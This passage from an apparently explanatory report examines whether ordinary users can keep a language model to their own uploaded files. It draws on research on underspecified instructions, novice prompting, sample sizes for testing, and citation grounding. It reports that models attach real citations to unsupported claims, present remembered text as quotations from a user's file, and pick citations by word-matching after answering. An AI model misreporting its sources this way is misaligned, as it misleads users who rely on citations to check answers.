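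Miller considered two explanations for the omissions. The students may have known the whole procedure and failed to express it, or they may never have worked it out. The data fit both. The difference matters for the tenant because a model that understands people well could guess what she wants but hasn't typed, but it can't recover a decision she has never made, such as what should happen when two of her files disagree.

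Even when people state an exception, they tend to put it at the end. Miller illustrates this with invented instructions for packing Christmas decorations, which begin with large red ones, twelve to a box, and end with a reminder to pack only the unbroken ones. Someone who carries out each line in turn, without first reading to the end, will already have packed the broken ones. In a chat, the tenant might ask three questions and then add "and only from my agreement, please". By then the model has answered all three without the restriction, and those answers stay in the conversation.

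### How far does a rule reach?

Many of the students' instructions made sense only in context. When the students referred to a file, a record or other data, 42% of the references were unclear from the step they appeared in. More than half of those were still unclear when read with the previous step. "My documents" is a reference of this kind. It could mean the files the tenant has already uploaded, or it could include the landlord's letter she adds ten minutes later. If the agency's assistant comes with its own guide for renters, the guide might count as well.

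People also leave out how long an instruction should stay in effect. Many smart-home products let people write *trigger-action rules* of the form "if this happens, then do that". The part after "if" can describe an event, which happens at a moment, or a state, which lasts. Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*, report two user studies in which people interpreted such rules inconsistently and made mistakes when writing rules to produce a particular result. Take the rule "If I'm at home, turn on the heating." Someone who thinks of being at home as a state may expect the heating to go off when she leaves. A system that treats her arrival as an event will turn the heating on and leave it on, because she never wrote a rule for turning it off.

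These rules are among the simplest kinds of program, but people can still get them wrong in many ways. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* identifies ten classes of bug, involving the order in which things happen, their timing and users' mistaken expectations. Better wording can prevent some of them. Zancanaro (2022) found signs that people distinguished events from states more easily when rules used "when" for events and "while" for states. Explaining how the system evaluates rules also seemed to help. *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* describes confusion between events and states as common among non-programmers and reports a test of a wider range of wordings on 85 of them.

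The tenant's sentence has the same ambiguity. "Use only my agreement" could apply to her current question or to everything she asks until she closes the chat. A smart-home system's design would settle this the same way every time, so she could at least learn from her mistakes. A language model may treat the sentence as a lasting rule on one occasion and not on another. Adding "for the rest of this chat" removes the ambiguity, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will still follow the rule an hour later.

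### Omissions that nobody notices

Research on spreadsheets suggests that people usually don't notice their own omissions, so they don't correct them. Panko (2003), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, asked 35 business students, each working alone, to build a two-year income forecast from a written description. Afterwards they estimated the chance that they had made an error at 18% on average, but 86% had made one. When Panko later showed one class these results and asked who thought their own spreadsheet was correct, well over half of those who had worked alone raised their hands.

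Another 45 students did the same task in groups of three. They were overconfident too, putting the chance of an error at 13% on average when 27% of the groups had made one. But their error rate was less than a third of the rate for students who worked alone. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only 15 groups, but the result suggests that the tenant might gain more from showing her instruction to a friend than from rereading it herself.

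Experience doesn't eliminate the problem. In a 1987 experiment by Brown and Gould that Panko describes, nine highly experienced people each built three spreadsheets. All nine made at least one error, yet on average they were "quite confident" in their work. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, adds that 44% of these spreadsheets were wrong without counting omissions, and 63% were wrong with omissions included.

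According to that later review, people stay confident despite making so many errors because they remember the mistakes they catch and don't know how many they miss. Each correction therefore makes them feel more careful. Across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people who inspected spreadsheets found about 60% of the errors. Omissions are especially hard to find because, unlike wrong formulas, they leave nothing to look at. They are hardest to find when the author left something out because of a misunderstanding.

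The percentages don't transfer to a sentence in a chat window such as "use only my documents." A spreadsheet has many cells, and someone can check its result by calculating it independently. The four-word instruction has no correct total, which if anything makes its omissions harder to find. The sentence is grammatical and the model replies politely, so the tenant sees no sign that she left a decision to the model.

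### Seven decisions in four words

The table lists decisions that the instruction "use only my documents" leaves open, each with a question from the tenant that would raise it. She has uploaded her agreement and the landlord's letter.

| Decision | Question | One possible reply | Another possible reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | May I look after a friend's dog for a weekend? | No, because the agreement bans pets | The agreement bans pets but doesn't mention visiting animals |
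| Arithmetic | What is the last day I can give notice? | A date worked out from the end date and the notice period | The documents don't give a day |
| Word meanings | Is "one month" four weeks or a calendar month? | The usual meaning of the term | The agreement doesn't define it |
| Partial answers | How much notice must I give, and can I send it by email? | The notice period, and a statement that nothing covers email | The documents don't answer this question |
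| Conflicting files | How much notice must I give? | One month in the agreement, three weeks in the letter | Three weeks, because the letter is newer |
| Outdated files | When does my tenancy end? | 1 August 2026 | 1 August 2026, with a note that the law has changed |
| Refusing or flagging | Who pays if the boiler breaks? | The documents don't say | The documents don't say, but here is the general rule, labelled as such |

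Seven choices between two replies allow 128 combinations. Even if a strict reader rules out the notes in the last two rows because they contain facts from outside the documents, 32 combinations remain that someone could defend as using only the documents. If the model behaves in one of these ways and the tenant wanted another, it has not clearly broken her instruction.

A researcher could use the definition of a grounded claim to settle some of these cases, and would accept the calculated date. But the tenant doesn't know that definition and hasn't given it to the model, and it doesn't settle the last three rows.

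The omissions in the table resemble those of Miller's students. The tenant relies on a sensible reader for inference, arithmetic and word meanings. She didn't state an exception for the changed law, probably because she has never heard of the change. She hasn't said whether "my documents" means all her files equally or the newest one first, so the scope is unclear when the files conflict. She also has no plan for failure, so the model has to decide what to do about the boiler and the half-answered question on email.

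Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems*, classify such problems for people who write prompts today. They reviewed research and advice from AI companies and sorted defects into six groups. The first, specification and intent, contains four types:

- an ambiguous instruction, such as "Make it better";
- missing constraints, such as a request for test cases that doesn't give their format or scope;
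- instructions that conflict;
- a prompt that doesn't reflect what the user really wants.

Other groups cover problems with the material in the prompt, its layout, the model's memory of earlier messages, cost, and upkeep over time. Tian and colleagues aimed for categories that don't overlap, but the tenant's four words fall into several. They omit constraints, and they don't reflect her intent, which is to find out when to move out. The outdated end date is another type of problem, incorrect information in the prompt. The suggested remedies are to verify the content or tell the model to double-check it. The first requires knowledge of housing law that the tenant lacks, and the second conflicts with telling the model to use only that content.

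The taxonomy comes from documents about prompting rather than observation of people, so it doesn't show which defects are most common. Its categories also mostly describe what a prompt contains or lacks when it is written. Miller's finding that people don't think of the "else" at all helps explain why advice to "add constraints" is hard to follow. The tenant would first have to imagine the questions her documents can't answer.

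### A fuller version

Someone who had thought through the table could write this:

> For the rest of this chat, take your facts from the files I have uploaded, including any I add later. You may do arithmetic and draw conclusions that must follow from the text, but show the steps. Give words their ordinary meaning, and tell me if an answer depends on a word the files don't define. If the files answer only part of my question, answer that part and say what is missing. If they don't answer it at all, reply "Not in your files" and stop. If two files disagree, quote both with their dates and don't choose between them. If you think a file is outdated or wrong, first tell me what it says, then add a separate note that begins "From outside your files".

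This determines the right response for every row of the table. The model should calculate the last day for giving notice, answer the first half of the question about email, and decline the question about the boiler. It should report the end date of 1 August 2026 and then add a labelled note warning her about the new law. A flat ban on outside knowledge would have prevented that warning.

But the new rules also have gaps. The question about notice triggers rule 5, because the agreement and the letter disagree. It may also trigger rule 6, because the model may treat three weeks as an error when the usual period is two months. The tenant could then get two figures from her files and a third in a note that casts doubt on a valid letter. Rule 5, which she wrote to stop the model from guessing, also stops it from reading a later document in the light of an earlier one, so it can't tell her the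 most useful thing, that the signed letter changes the agreement.

Rule 4 has a different flaw. "Not in your files" is a claim about everything she uploaded, although the model may have seen only the parts that a search returned. "I didn't find this in the parts I read" would be more accurate, but she would have to know how retrieval works to think of that wording.

It is also unclear whether a ban on pets "necessarily" covers the friend's dog during a two-night stay. Rule 1 allows only conclusions that must follow, so a cautious model may apply rule 4 and decline, while another may apply rule 3 and explain what the agreement does and doesn't cover. Longer instructions replace some questions about what the tenant wants with questions about which rule applies.

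A model may also follow each rule less often when it is given more rules. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. When a prompt contained one requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time on average. When it contained 19, GPT-4o met each one 85.0% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 79.7%. At 85%, an average answer breaks almost three of the 19 requirements. Some of the requirements conflicted, but many of the failures involved no conflict. For instance, GPT-4o became 81.3% less likely to use analogies and examples.

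The tenant's version is shorter than those prompts, and most of its rules apply only to certain questions, so it may suffer less from having several rules. Still, each added rule can make the model follow the others less reliably, so a rule the model would have followed anyway may not be worth stating. Yang and colleagues tried a program that searched for the best set of requirements to include. It raised the average rate at which Llama met all the requirements, stated or not, by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. But the program needed an automatic check for every requirement, and a tenant with one lease can't build all of those.

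### Leaving the gaps to the model

Perhaps the tenant shouldn't bother writing rules. The computers of 1981 could do nothing with an instruction that lacked an "else". A language model has been trained on a vast number of instructions and their results, so it is more like the people who told Miller that "of course" you go on to the next person. It can already do the arithmetic and interpret "month", and the way it fills in the rest may be better than rules from someone who has never written any.

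Yang and colleagues tested how well models fill such gaps. They gave three models prompts that stated ten of a task's 20 requirements, and checked whether the answers met the other ten. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That figure was highest for format requirements, at 70.7%, probably because most people like the same things, such as a summary at the beginning. Models also met 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing prompts without being told them, so professional developers don't seem to know which gaps they can leave.

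For requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as a warning about bad weather, the figure was 22.9%. This is a problem for the tenant, because most of her gaps are about what to do if the files conflict, if one is outdated or if the answer is missing. People forget these cases because they don't come up in an ordinary question, and models evidently have trouble predicting them too.

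The models in this test were GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The reasoning model, o3-mini, filled more gaps than Llama (44.7% against about 37%), so newer models probably fill more still. The requirements were ones that at least one of three annotators considered important, not ones that a particular user had in mind, so it may be reasonable for a model to ignore some of them.

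A model that correctly guesses what a user left unstated can also stop doing so when the company updates it. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama. Most updates left behaviour unchanged or improved it, but compliance with 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20% after an update, nearly twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, the model became 48% less likely to produce answers that a reader could skim, even with the same prompts. Suppose the tenant's assistant has always warned her about outdated clauses without being asked. If an update ends that habit, she won't be able to tell whether an answer has no warning because none is needed or because the assistant has stopped giving them.

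Stating a requirement reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, GPT-5.1 did much worse than GPT-5, even though every request told the model to use only the provided context. Stability between model versions therefore isn't enough on its own to justify a fuller instruction.

Yang and colleagues consider the problem less serious for ordinary users than for developers, because a user's prompt usually has to work only once and she can try again until the answer satisfies her. That holds for a travel plan or a product description, which she can judge by reading. But the tenant uses her instruction because she can't easily judge the answer. A reply with the wrong notice period may satisfy her, so she has no reason to try again.

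Better guessing also can't help where users want different things. A solicitor preparing a dispute may want the end date exactly as the agreement gives it, with no comment, while the tenant, who needs to book a removal van, wants the warning. Both might type "use only my documents", and no default suits them both. A human assistant could ask which they meant. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), reviewing earlier research, reports that follow-up questions helped models resolve incomplete descriptions of software problems, but that models still had difficulty detecting ambiguous instructions.

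It therefore makes sense for the tenant to use her few extra words on points where sensible readers would disagree, and leave arithmetic and word meanings to the model. She could write, "If my files disagree or don't answer, tell me, and keep anything from outside them in a separate note." This covers the conflicting notice periods, the boiler and the outdated end date, and still lets the model point out that the letter changes the agreement.

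## Can non-experts write and test such an instruction?

The tenant could use a sentence like that, but she would have to think of it herself and then test whether it works. Several research groups have watched people without AI training try to write and test other kinds of prompts.

### Judging a prompt by one conversation

The best-known of these studies, *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023), asked ten people with no expertise in AI to improve a chatbot that talks a cook through a recipe. The participants wrote instructions in plain English, chatted with the bot, and revised the instructions when they didn't like a reply. Their tool also let them test instructions systematically over many conversations, but they avoided doing so.

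The non-experts drew conclusions from very few examples. They tended to consider the problem solved if a change produced a good reply once, and to drop the idea if it failed once. They also treated the model like a person, expecting it to understand whatever a human helper would, and were reluctant to show it examples of the replies they wanted.

The model was a version of GPT-3, which followed instructions much less reliably than current models. Talking to a 2026 model as if it were a person often works well. But judging a prompt by one reply is still a mistake, because a failure that happens one time in twenty usually won't show up in it.

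### Knowing what to ask for

Before testing an instruction, a user has to know what she wants in enough detail to say it, a difficulty that Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) named in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*. "Write a toast for Taylor," for example, leaves out that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring and likes golf. Design researchers had long described two gaps between people and machines: working out how to make the machine do something, and understanding what it did. A chat window seems to close the first gap by letting the user simply say what she wants, but she still has to work out what to say.

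The *gulf of envisioning* is the gap between a person's initial intention and a prompt that would get a good result. It has three parts: not knowing what the model can do, how to instruct it, and what a good output would look like. The tenant may not know whether the model read her whole agreement or only some passages. She may not know that she has to tell it what to do when the agreement doesn't cover her question. If she has never pictured a good answer to the boiler question, she may be pleased with "Your landlord must repair it" and not notice that this claim isn't grounded in her documents.

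This theory is based on cognitive science rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show how wide the gulf is for any particular task. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf as a core challenge that calls for both better interfaces and models that understand people better.

### What failing prompts leave out

The largest experiment of this kind concerns computer code. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) gave 120 students who had completed exactly one programming course eight problems each, at the level of that course. Each problem consisted of a few inputs and their correct outputs, with no written description to copy. The student described the task in English, a model turned the description into a program, and a website tested the program and displayed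 the result. Students could revise their descriptions as often as they liked.

On average, the students eventually solved 57% of their problems, and only 24% of their attempts succeeded. They were persistent; one solved a problem on the 32nd attempt, and another gave up after 26.

Many students blamed their wording. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation by analysing 1,749 prompts that 80 students had written in the same experiment. For each problem, experienced teachers listed the facts, or "clues", that a description needed. In a problem about adding up a grocery bill with sales tax, one student explained the multiplication and the tax correctly, but the program failed until the student added that the result should have two decimal places.

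Students' final prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they contained every clue and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. The comparison is slightly circular because the teachers chose the clues partly by looking at what successful prompts contained. Students who remembered every clue may also have been better at describing things in general.

Lucchetti and colleagues ran a cleaner test of wording. They changed only the technical terms in the prompts, replacing them with other terms that students used, and ran both versions through two newer models. Replacing a student's informal term with the standard one did not reliably improve the results. Some changes in the other direction made the results worse, mostly when the new word meant something else to a programmer, such as "print" instead of "return".

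If this carries over to documents, the tenant would gain little by changing "use only my agreement" to "rely exclusively on my agreement". She would gain more by adding "and tell me if it doesn't cover my question", which addresses a case she had left out. However, in Thakur and colleagues' test, changing only the template roughly doubled one small model's abstentions, and nobody could have predicted that by reading the two templates.

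### Rewording instead of rethinking

People often reword a failed prompt when they should be looking for missing information. Lucchetti and colleagues studied loops, in which a student's edits led back to a failure the student had already seen. Students who got into a loop solved the problem 30% of the time, compared with 72% for those who didn't. Most loops contained only rewordings, although the prompt was usually missing an important clue. Of the 44 attempts that escaped from a loop, 33 did so after the student added a new clue or gave more detail about an old one. Harder problems probably caused more loops, so the loops may not explain the whole difference in success.

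*Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise* (2024) found a similar habit among people who write prompts at work. In the editing sessions of 57 users, the most common kind of edit changed the text but kept its meaning.

Rewording an instruction makes sense to someone who thinks the model responds to particular words, since they will be looking for the right one. In Nguyen and colleagues' interviews, 46 of the 120 students guessed that the model worked by spotting keywords, and some of those students thought it looked the keywords up in a kind of dictionary.

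The model's randomness makes the theory hard to disprove. Students resubmitted an unchanged prompt 107 times, and 86 times the model wrote a substantially different program. One student asked, "If I'm not changing anything, why is that changing?" In 70 other cases, a student edited a prompt, got the same faulty program again, and gave up. A tenant who rewords her instruction and then gets a better answer can't tell whether the new words helped or she would have got that answer anyway.

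### Two attempts to teach it

Teaching might help if people leave things out because they don't realise how much the model needs. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (2024), Ma, Shen and colleagues randomly assigned 30 novices to one of two kinds of training. Before and after the training, each participant saw examples of a working chatbot or game and wrote a prompt to reproduce it. One chatbot gave travel advice and began each response with a short summary. The score was the average of the percentage of requirements that the prompt stated correctly and the percentage of desired features that appeared when a model followed it.

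Half of the participants watched a popular video on prompting, which recommended techniques such as giving the model a persona, and then practised with ChatGPT. Their average score rose by less than one point. The other half practised only stating requirements, while a tutoring program pointed out what they had missed. Their score rose from 22% to 41%, and the number of requirements they left out fell from 5.6 to 3.2 per person. The number they got wrong rose from 0.5 to 0.7.

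The training also changed how people revised their prompts. At the end, participants tried out one of their prompts and could then revise it. Of the 15 who had watched the video, 5 changed nothing, 8 made superficial edits and 2 changed a requirement. In the other group, 8 of 15 made meaningful changes to requirements.

This is a large effect for 40 minutes of practice, but the trained group still scored well under half. The tutoring would also be hard to reproduce, because the tutor compared each participant's list with a complete list written by experts, and a tenant who had such a list wouldn't need the tutor. For document constraints, though, much of the list would be the same for everyone, since almost anyone who uploads files will eventually ask about something missing, outdated or contradictory. A product could prompt users about those cases when they type "use only my documents".

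A stronger model doesn't seem to make stated requirements less important. When Ma and colleagues ran the participants' prompts through two models, the correlation between requirement quality and output quality was 0.71 with GPT-4o and 0.80 with the newer o3-mini. The stronger model followed the prompts more closely, so its output also reflected what they left out.

*Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (Tran, Marwan and Price, 2026) analyses results from a trial with 55 engineering students. One group spent 45 minutes learning to describe a program's inputs, outputs and unusual cases, using a fill-in template. The control group spent the same time learning to read code. Both groups took a test of eight prompt-writing problems before and after.

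| | Prompting lesson | Code-reading lesson | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in test score | +10.8 points | +1.1 points | Not significant (*p* = 0.056) |
| Change in confidence | +35.4 points | +21.9 points | Significant (*p* = 0.029) |

The lesson may well have worked. The estimated benefit was about three-quarters of a problem out of eight, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about one and a half problems. But the group that took the lesson had also practised on problems in the same format as the test, so part of the benefit could come from familiarity with the format. The first author taught every session, which could have helped too.

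The control group's confidence is more worrying. These students learned nothing about prompting and scored about the same as before, yet they felt much more able to write prompts and judge the results. Both groups had started with low confidence, around 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, so they may have underrated themselves at first. Even so, given this result and the confidence of Panko's spreadsheet authors, the tenant can't take her growing confidence in her instruction as a sign that it is getting better.

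### How many tests are enough?

The students in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment at least found out whether each program worked. The tenant would have to test her instruction herself, by asking questions with it in place and checking each answer against her files.

Suppose the model breaks the constraint on 5% of questions, and the breaks are independent. The chance that *n* tests are all clean is then 0.95^*n*, or about 60% for ten tests, so a tenant who tries ten questions and sees no problem has learned very little. She needs 59 clean tests, with no failures, to rule out a 5% rate with 95% confidence.

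| True rate of breaks | Chance that ten tests are all clean | Clean tests needed to rule out this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 2% | 82% | 149 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

These numbers apply only if she sees no breaks and would recognise any that occurred. If she sees one, she needs 93 tests in total to rule out a 5% break rate. If she notices only 60% of breaks, about the share of errors people find when they inspect spreadsheets, a 5% rate looks to her like 3%, and she needs 99 clean tests to rule it out.

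People ask far fewer questions than this. In *Attribution Gradients* (2025), a study of tools for checking AI answers against research papers, participants who could question the papers through a chatbot asked 2.4 questions on average. One of them took 47 seconds to go through an answer, its source and a follow-up question. At that speed, 59 checks would take about 46 minutes, though many checks would be slower.

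Comparing two wordings is harder still. If one version of the instruction fails on 10% of questions and another on 5%, she would need about 430 questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. She would need far fewer to detect a large difference, such as a little over 20 for each version if an extra clause cuts failures from 40% to 5%. With a small test, she can therefore tell whether an instruction works at all, but not which of two decent instructions is better.

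Trial and error also produces false successes. Suppose a model fails on 20% of questions however the tenant words her instruction. Any one wording has an 11% chance of passing all ten of her tests, and if she tries up to five wordings, the chance that one passes is 43%. She would then trust an instruction that is no better than the ones she rejected. To avoid this, she should test her final wording on new questions.

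### Choosing the questions

The tenant can learn more from ten test questions if she asks about things the agreement leaves out. Suppose the model never breaks the constraint when the agreement contains the answer, but does so 30% of the time when it doesn't. If nine of her questions are about clauses she can see and one is about the boiler, which the agreement doesn't cover, she has a 70% chance of seeing no violation. If all ten are about things the agreement leaves out, that chance falls to 3%.

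She can also make a copy of the agreement, change the notice period to an unusual one such as 37 days, and ask how much notice she must give. If the answer is still "one month" or "two months", the model isn't relying on the copy. Xu and colleagues used this method on scientific papers, and it takes no programming. It works best in a new chat that doesn't include the original.

Such tests measure the failure rate on difficult questions, not on the mix of questions she will usually ask. That helps her find weaknesses, but ten error-free answers about missing clauses wouldn't show that the model handles the landlord's letter correctly. She would need to test that separately, and test again whenever the company changes the model.

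Someone with three questions about one lease is better off checking the three answers than testing the instruction. The letting agency's employee, whose one-line instruction is used for every tenant, could reasonably spend a day testing it on 150 questions.

Software could take over some of this work. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning assistant that turns a user's plain-language rules into formal logic, then translates them back into English for the user to confirm. A separate program checks the model's plan against the rules and reports any violations. In one example, a counsellor has to escort family members to a room one at a time without leaving certain pairs alone together. Twelve people tried the system and thought it improved the results and their control over them.

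The tenant could use the step in which the system restates her rules. If it displayed "When your files don't answer, I will add general advice", she would see a decision she hadn't known she was making. The automatic check is harder to adapt. A program can determine with certainty whether a given plan leaves two people alone in a room, but checking whether a lease supports a sentence requires interpreting what they mean, and the available checkers make mistakes.

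### The missing experiment

Most of this research is about writing code or designing chatbots. There appears to be no published study in which ordinary users write, test, and revise an instruction to keep a model to their own documents.

*Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) comes fairly close to testing this. It asked people with no aviation experience nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages, and let them use the manual, an assistant that searched it, or both. But the manual contained the answers to all nine questions, so participants never faced a case where the assistant should decline to answer. They also weren't asked to write rules for the assistant. In *Attribution Gradients*, one participant asked the chatbot where its answers came from and two asked it for contradictory evidence. This shows that some people think to check without being told to, but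 not whether they could have stopped the chatbot from adding facts of its own.

The results on code could be too pessimistic for the tenant, because her instruction is one sentence instead of a full description of a program, and current models follow instructions far better than the one the students used. The results could also be too optimistic, because the students had taken a programming course, knew what the correct output was, and saw at once when they had failed. When a model gives the tenant an answer that the agreement doesn't support, the answer is still fluent and looks like all the others.

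An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would give people a lease and a goal, such as finding out when they can move out, and ask them to write their own instruction. Some of their questions would have no answer in the lease, and some clauses would contradict what the model learned in training. People could test and revise for as long as they liked, but without the pass-or-fail signal that the students had. Each person would then predict how often their final instruction would fail, and the researchers would run it on several hundred new questions, alongside the plain instruction "use only my documents".

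## Can users notice when a model leaves their documents?

The tenant can still check each answer, even if she can't predict how often her instruction will fail. Many document products attach citations, which link a sentence in the answer to a passage in a file. A citation protects her only if the passage supports the sentence and she opens the passage.

### What the products offer

The best-known product of this kind is Google's Gemini Notebook, called NotebookLM until July 2026. Users upload files and ask questions about them. It has more than 30 million users, according to Google vice-president Josh Woodward in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* (2026). According to Google's *Use chat in NotebookLM*, hovering over a citation displays the quoted text, and selecting it opens the passage in context. The tenant could select the citation beside "one month" to see the notice clause.

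Google (2026) promised students answers "based strictly on their class content" when it offered them personal notebooks through its Classroom software. The boundary is less clear elsewhere. Google's *Take your notebooks further by adding NotebookLM as a source* (2026) announced that business users could add a notebook to the Gemini app, a general assistant. Because the app also answers questions without a notebook, users have to keep track of where they are typing.

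General assistants accept files too, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes advice on keeping answers grounded in them. It recommends telling the model to use only the supplied documents and explicitly allowing it to say "I don't know". For documents of more than 20,000 tokens, it suggests asking first for word-for-word quotations and then for an answer based only on those. The model can also review its draft, look for a quotation that supports each claim, and delete any claim without one. Anthropic writes that these techniques significantly reduce invented claims but "don't eliminate them entirely", though it gives no figures.

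### Copied quotations and written ones

When the tenant types "quote the clause", the model writes the quotation itself, so it can change a word or invent a clause number. Some products avoid this by having ordinary software copy the text. Anthropic's *Citations*, a guide for developers, describes a feature that splits each document into sentences before the model receives it. The model marks which sentences support each part of its answer, and software turns these marks into the quoted text and its location. Anthropic guarantees that every citation points to a real place in the documents.

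The software developer Simon Willison credits Matt Yeung with describing this approach, which Yeung called "deterministic quoting". Willison values it because users can confirm that the quoted text came from their documents.

The guarantee covers the quotation but not the claim beside it. A model could write "You must give two months' notice" and attach an accurate quotation of the clause that requires one month. A claim may also have no citation. The feature doesn't guarantee a citation for every field in a table of extracted facts, so Anthropic tells developers to check that each field has at least one.

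Suppose a tenant asks a model about her rental agreement, and it answers "You must give one month's notice (clause 7)". The citation exists if the agreement has a clause 7. It supports the claim if clause 7 sets the notice period at one month. The model relied on it if it took the figure from clause 7 and not from leases in its training data. The tenant can check in seconds whether the citation exists, and she can read the clause to see whether it supports the claim, but she can't see whether the model relied on it.

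### Real citations, unsupported claims

Lawyers were among the first to buy tools that promised answers from a trusted collection. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) tested three of these tools on 202 legal questions. Seventy of the questions concerned law that varies by place or has changed over time, and 22 rested on a false premise. An answer counted as accurate only if it was correct and cited relevant sources that supported it. Lexis+ AI met this standard on 65% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 42%. The remaining answers included refusals and correct answers without citations, which the researchers counted as incomplete.

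Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It linked to a real case that a different judge had decided. Its maker had advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", but here that was true only in that the link led to a real document. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases. A user can catch an invented case with a quick search, but to notice that a real case doesn't support the claim, they have to open it, understand it and compare it with the answer.

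A later study, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), tested three legal tools, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on 200 questions about American law. The tools matched or beat the lawyers on accuracy, and all four AI products scored within four points of one another, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Vals AI used different products and questions from the Stanford study, so its results don't show how much the products in that study have improved.

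Legal tools search a publisher's database, whereas the tenant supplies her own files. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, ran a test closer to her situation. They collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. They gave Gemini and NotebookLM 10, 100 or all 300 documents, and ChatGPT 10 or 100, because its projects held at most 100. They asked each tool five questions, from broad to very specific, about each set it received. One researcher checked the 40 responses sentence by sentence.

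Twelve responses contained at least one unsupported statement. The rate was 13% for NotebookLM (2 of 15) and 40% for each of the other two tools. The sample is too small to support Hagar and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of tool matters more than the wording of the prompt. If all three tools had the same underlying rate, a gap this large between NotebookLM and the others would still arise by chance about 15% of the time.

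The kind of error is more informative than the rate. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. Instead, they described an article as "written for a general audience" without support in the text, or presented a senator's opinion as fact. The same error would change "I believe the boiler is in good order" in the landlord's letter to "The boiler is in good order", with a citation to the letter. A tenant who checked the letter would find the words "boiler" and "good order" and might well accept the claim.

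### A hundred and two papers

Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, ran a more thorough test with newer models. They gave 102 papers to NotebookLM and two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, which work with files on the user's computer. The papers all mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Schultz had already led a published review of the same papers, so the researchers knew what was in them.

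In one task, each tool filled in a table with a row for every paper, including a supporting quotation and its page number. A program searched the papers for each quotation. All 100 of Codex's quotations and all 101 of Claude Code's were exact. NotebookLM altered the wording of 7 of its 101 quotations, and 52 of the 94 exact ones were not on the page it gave. These errors probably occurred because the model writes the quotations in table cells, whereas the passage that opens when a reader selects a citation comes straight from the source.

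The tools also wrote a review of the papers. The prompt banned outside knowledge, required a source and page for every claim, and gave the tools a sentence to use when the papers didn't settle something. NotebookLM included two direct quotations. It gave the wrong page number for one and attributed the other to a paper that doesn't contain it. The second quotation comes from a referee's comment on that paper's manuscript. NotebookLM was supposed to have only the published papers, so it probably learned the comment in training and presented it as a quotation from the user's file.

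Two experts rated the reviews without knowing which tool had written each one. Their average accuracy scores ranged from 3.6 to 4.3 out of 5, but they found errors that a check of the quotations would have missed. NotebookLM wrote that there was "absolute consensus" on one point, although the prompt had told it not to call anything a consensus unless the papers demonstrated one. One review described the plume as moist, although it is dry by the original definition. Several of the papers make the same error, so a reader who checked the claim against them would have found support for it.

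On other tasks, too, models often cite real sources that do not fully support their claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited references that three models gave when answering open questions in biomedicine. Two of the models almost never invented a reference. However, a language model used as a judge found that only 37% of 4,649 real references fully supported the accompanying claim, while 47% supported part of it and 16% were to the wrong paper. A second language model put the share of wrong papers at 11%. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so some of the papers rated as partial support may contain the missing support in their full text.

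### Did the model use what it cites?

A model can write an answer first and then look for a passage to cite. To test for this, Wallat and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, took statements for which a model had cited a source and added them to randomly chosen documents. The model cited the random document in 116 of 936 cases (12%). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the random documents did contain the statements once they were added.

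In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) copied only four words of a model's answer into a different document. In one example, a small model named Heath Ledger as the actor who plays the Joker and cited an article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the article was still available.

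Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia and for 3% on one based on web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better overall. The experiment shows that citations can follow matching words instead of meaning, but not that the original answer came from memory.

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what makes another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, start a citation. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then swapped parts of the model's internal activity between the two runs to identify the parts responsible. Citation depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. When they strengthened the parts involved, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had left out, and its answers hardly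 changed. Answering and citing therefore seem to be partly separate processes, at least in this model and for questions about single facts.

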